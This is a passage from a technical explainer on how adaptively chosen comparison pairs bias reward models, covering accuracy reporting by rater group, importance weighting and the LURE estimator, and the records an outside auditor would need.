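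Ideally, the developer would report accuracy for every combination of group, topic and value dimension, but this quickly requires too many answers. Three groups, three topics and two dimensions make 18 combinations, which would need 5,814 answers at a margin of error of five points. A more practical approach is to report accuracy separately by group, by topic and by dimension, along with a few important combinations chosen in advance, such as one group's answers about medical frankness.

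Measuring accuracy can also fail to reveal a badly scaled reward. In the example of two groups who disagreed about frankness, counting correct predictions couldn't distinguish a weight of 0.63 from one of 0.21. The developer should therefore also compare predicted and actual percentages within each group.

A reward model may have low accuracy for a group because of adaptive selection, or because it can't represent the group's preferences whichever pairs the members see. To isolate the effect of selection, the developer needs to fit the same kind of model to random pairs.

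This is easy for a small model. In the two-group example, 400 answers to randomly chosen pairs would estimate the representative weight of 0.24 with a standard error of about 0.04, so the weight of 0.63 from uncertainty sampling would clearly be different. A large reward model can't learn much from 400 answers, so the developer could train one version on 1,000 answers to randomly chosen pairs and another on 1,000 answers to adaptively chosen pairs, then test both on the reference sample.

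Testing both versions on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise. If they predict different winners for 15% of 323 pairs, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for separate samples of 323 pairs each. But the reference sample and the 1,000 random training answers together would use 39% of a 5,000-answer budget, so a small project may have to accept a wider margin.

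A cheaper test keeps the adaptive reward $r$ and fits only a few corrections to it:

$$r_{\text{new}} = a\,r + \sum_k b_k d_k.$$

Here $d_k$ measures how strongly a response expresses value dimension $k$, such as caution. If the adaptive reward gives the right weights, $a$ should be near 1 and every $b_k$ near 0. A clearly positive $b$ for caution means the reward gives caution too little weight on representative pairs. An $a$ of 0.5 means the reward's score differences are twice as large as they should be, although ordinary overfitting can cause this too. The developer should fit these corrections on half of the reference sample and test them on the other half.

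### Importance weighting

The developer can also correct the adaptive answers without discarding them. As explained earlier, the fit of a misspecified reward depends on each pair's share of the answers. Importance weighting restores the pool's proportions by multiplying the penalty for each answer by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{share of the pool}}{\text{share of the answers}}.$$

Suppose the developer has 400 answers from the pool with 80% everyday and 20% contested pairs, and 300 of them (75%) are about contested pairs. Suppose also that the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of frankness.

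| | Everyday pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 80% | 20% |
| Answers | 100 | 300 |
| Weight per answer | 0.80/0.25 = 3.2 | 0.20/0.75 = 0.27 |
| Total weight | 320 | 80 |
| Raters choosing the franker response | 70% | 45% |

Adding weights raises the franker response's win rate from 51% to 65% and the reward's frankness weight from 0.05 to 0.62, the same as a large random sample would give.

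This correction makes the estimate less precise, because a small number of answers now determines most of the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{400^2}{100(3.2)^2 + 300(0.267)^2} \approx 153.$$

The 400 weighted answers are about as precise as 153 random ones for estimating an average over the pool. A developer who wants only that average would have done better to choose 400 pairs at random. The adaptive answers are still useful for studying the contested pairs, because 300 of them are about those pairs, compared with the 80 expected in a random sample of 400.

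### Corrected estimators and large neural networks

The example has only two kinds of pair. In a real collection, the chance of selecting any particular pair changes after each answer, and the rule usually doesn't choose the same pair twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that simple importance weights are biased in this situation. They derive two corrected estimators and recommend the second, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). It gives the $m$-th answer a weight of

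$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the pool, $M$ is the total number of answers and $q_m$ is the chance that the rule would pick that pair at that step. If every remaining pair has the same chance, all the weights are 1. With a pool of a million and 5,000 answers, a first pair that was five times as likely as average to be chosen gets a weight of about 0.20. If it was only a tenth as likely as average, its weight is about 9.96.

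A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair gives every other pair zero chance of being chosen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or picking a pair uniformly at random some fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. The second method limits every weight to about $1/\epsilon$, or about 10 if 10% of questions are random.

They tested the estimators by training models on adaptively chosen data. When linear regression fitted a straight line to curved data, weighting brought the line much closer to the one that the full pool would have given. But weighting made a neural network slightly less accurate at classifying images of handwritten digits, even though it removed the bias from the estimated loss. In other experiments with neural networks, weighting gave similar or slightly worse results.

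They attribute this to two errors that were partly cancelling out. A flexible network overfits, so its loss on the training data is too low. Adaptive selection picks unusually hard examples, which makes the estimated loss too high and discourages overfitting. Weighting removes the second error but leaves the first.

Importance weighting is likely to help a reward model with only a few parameters, as it did the linear regression. A fully trained language model could respond more like the neural network. But the networks in these experiments had about 80,000 parameters and learned from images, and the experiments didn't include groups of raters with different values. When raters disagree, the mix of pairs can affect even a very flexible reward, as shown earlier. The developer should fit the reward with and without importance weights and compare the two on the random reference sample.

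Weighting is much safer for evaluation, because the model is fixed and can't overfit to the test answers. Other researchers now choose test questions adaptively and correct the results with LURE. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to language models, and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines weighted human labels with model predictions so that fewer labels are needed.

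The best selection rule for testing differs from the best one for training. *Active Testing* found that a rule like BALD did worse than simple entropy, because noisy answers contribute to a model's error even though they teach it little. These methods could make an evaluation with few labels more precise, but a plain random sample is easier for an outsider to verify because it doesn't depend on correctly recorded selection probabilities.

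### What the weights leave uncorrected

Weights can't recover information about pairs that had no chance of being selected. If the rule never asks about everyday pairs, there are no answers about them to weight. The developer also has to know each pair's selection probability, which may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards if the rule chose whole batches together or someone removed pairs by hand.

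Weights based on pairs also don't correct the mix of raters. In the worked example, suppose a minority makes up 30% of the target population. On contested pairs, 60% of the majority and 10% of the minority choose the franker response, which gives the overall figure of 45%. If a rater-selection rule sends 60% of the contested questions to the minority, the franker response wins 30% of the time. The weight of 0.27 restores contested pairs to their share of the pool but leaves the franker response's win rate on them at 30%. To correct that rate, the developer needs the probability of selecting each combination of pair and rater.

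Even a perfect correction only restores the representative fit. The corrected frankness weight of 0.62 predicts that 65% of raters will choose the franker response in contested pairs, but only 45% of all raters and 10% of the minority do. The uncorrected weight of 0.05 predicts 51%, which is closer for both groups. Importance weighting therefore makes the reward more representative of the pool but less accurate for the minority on contested pairs.

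### Records for an outside audit

Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply their bootstrap correction to the real essays because the exact specification of the selection algorithm was unavailable. They recommend publishing the code and suitably anonymised comparison data. For a reward model, an outside auditor would need

- the full pool, including pairs that nobody answered, with the topic and value labels and the method used to assign them;
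- the code for the selection rule, its random seeds and a copy of the reward model from each round;
- for every question, its place in the sequence, the pairs available at that point, the probability of selecting the pair, and whether it belonged to the random reference sample;
- an anonymous code for each rater, relevant group information, and the probability of assigning that rater to the question;
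- every answer, including early, skipped and excluded ones, with the order in which the responses appeared and the reason for any exclusion;
- the target population, topic quotas, exposure caps and stopping rule, with the dates of any changes.

The stopping rule matters because a developer who stops collecting comparisons once a reliability figure looks good may stop too early, as *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* warns about essay marking. Excluded answers should also be checked, since a filter for "unreliable" raters can remove people with minority views.

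Storage is rarely an obstacle. Saving a four-byte score for each of a million pairs in each of 100 rounds takes about 400 megabytes. Privacy is harder to protect, since a rater's group and answers together may reveal who they are. The developer can give auditors controlled access to the detailed records and publish only summaries.

With these records, an auditor can rerun a few rounds from the saved reward models and random seeds to see whether the rule selects the same pairs. The auditor can also calculate the concentration measures described earlier and check that the LURE weights average about 1. An average far from 1 suggests that the recorded probabilities are wrong, although a few very large weights can also cause this by chance.

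The auditor should also collect a new random sample, which requires only the pool, the finished reward model and access to suitable raters. A sample of 969 answers, at $1 to $10 each, would cost roughly $1,000 to $10,000 and would measure accuracy for each of three groups to within about five percentage points.
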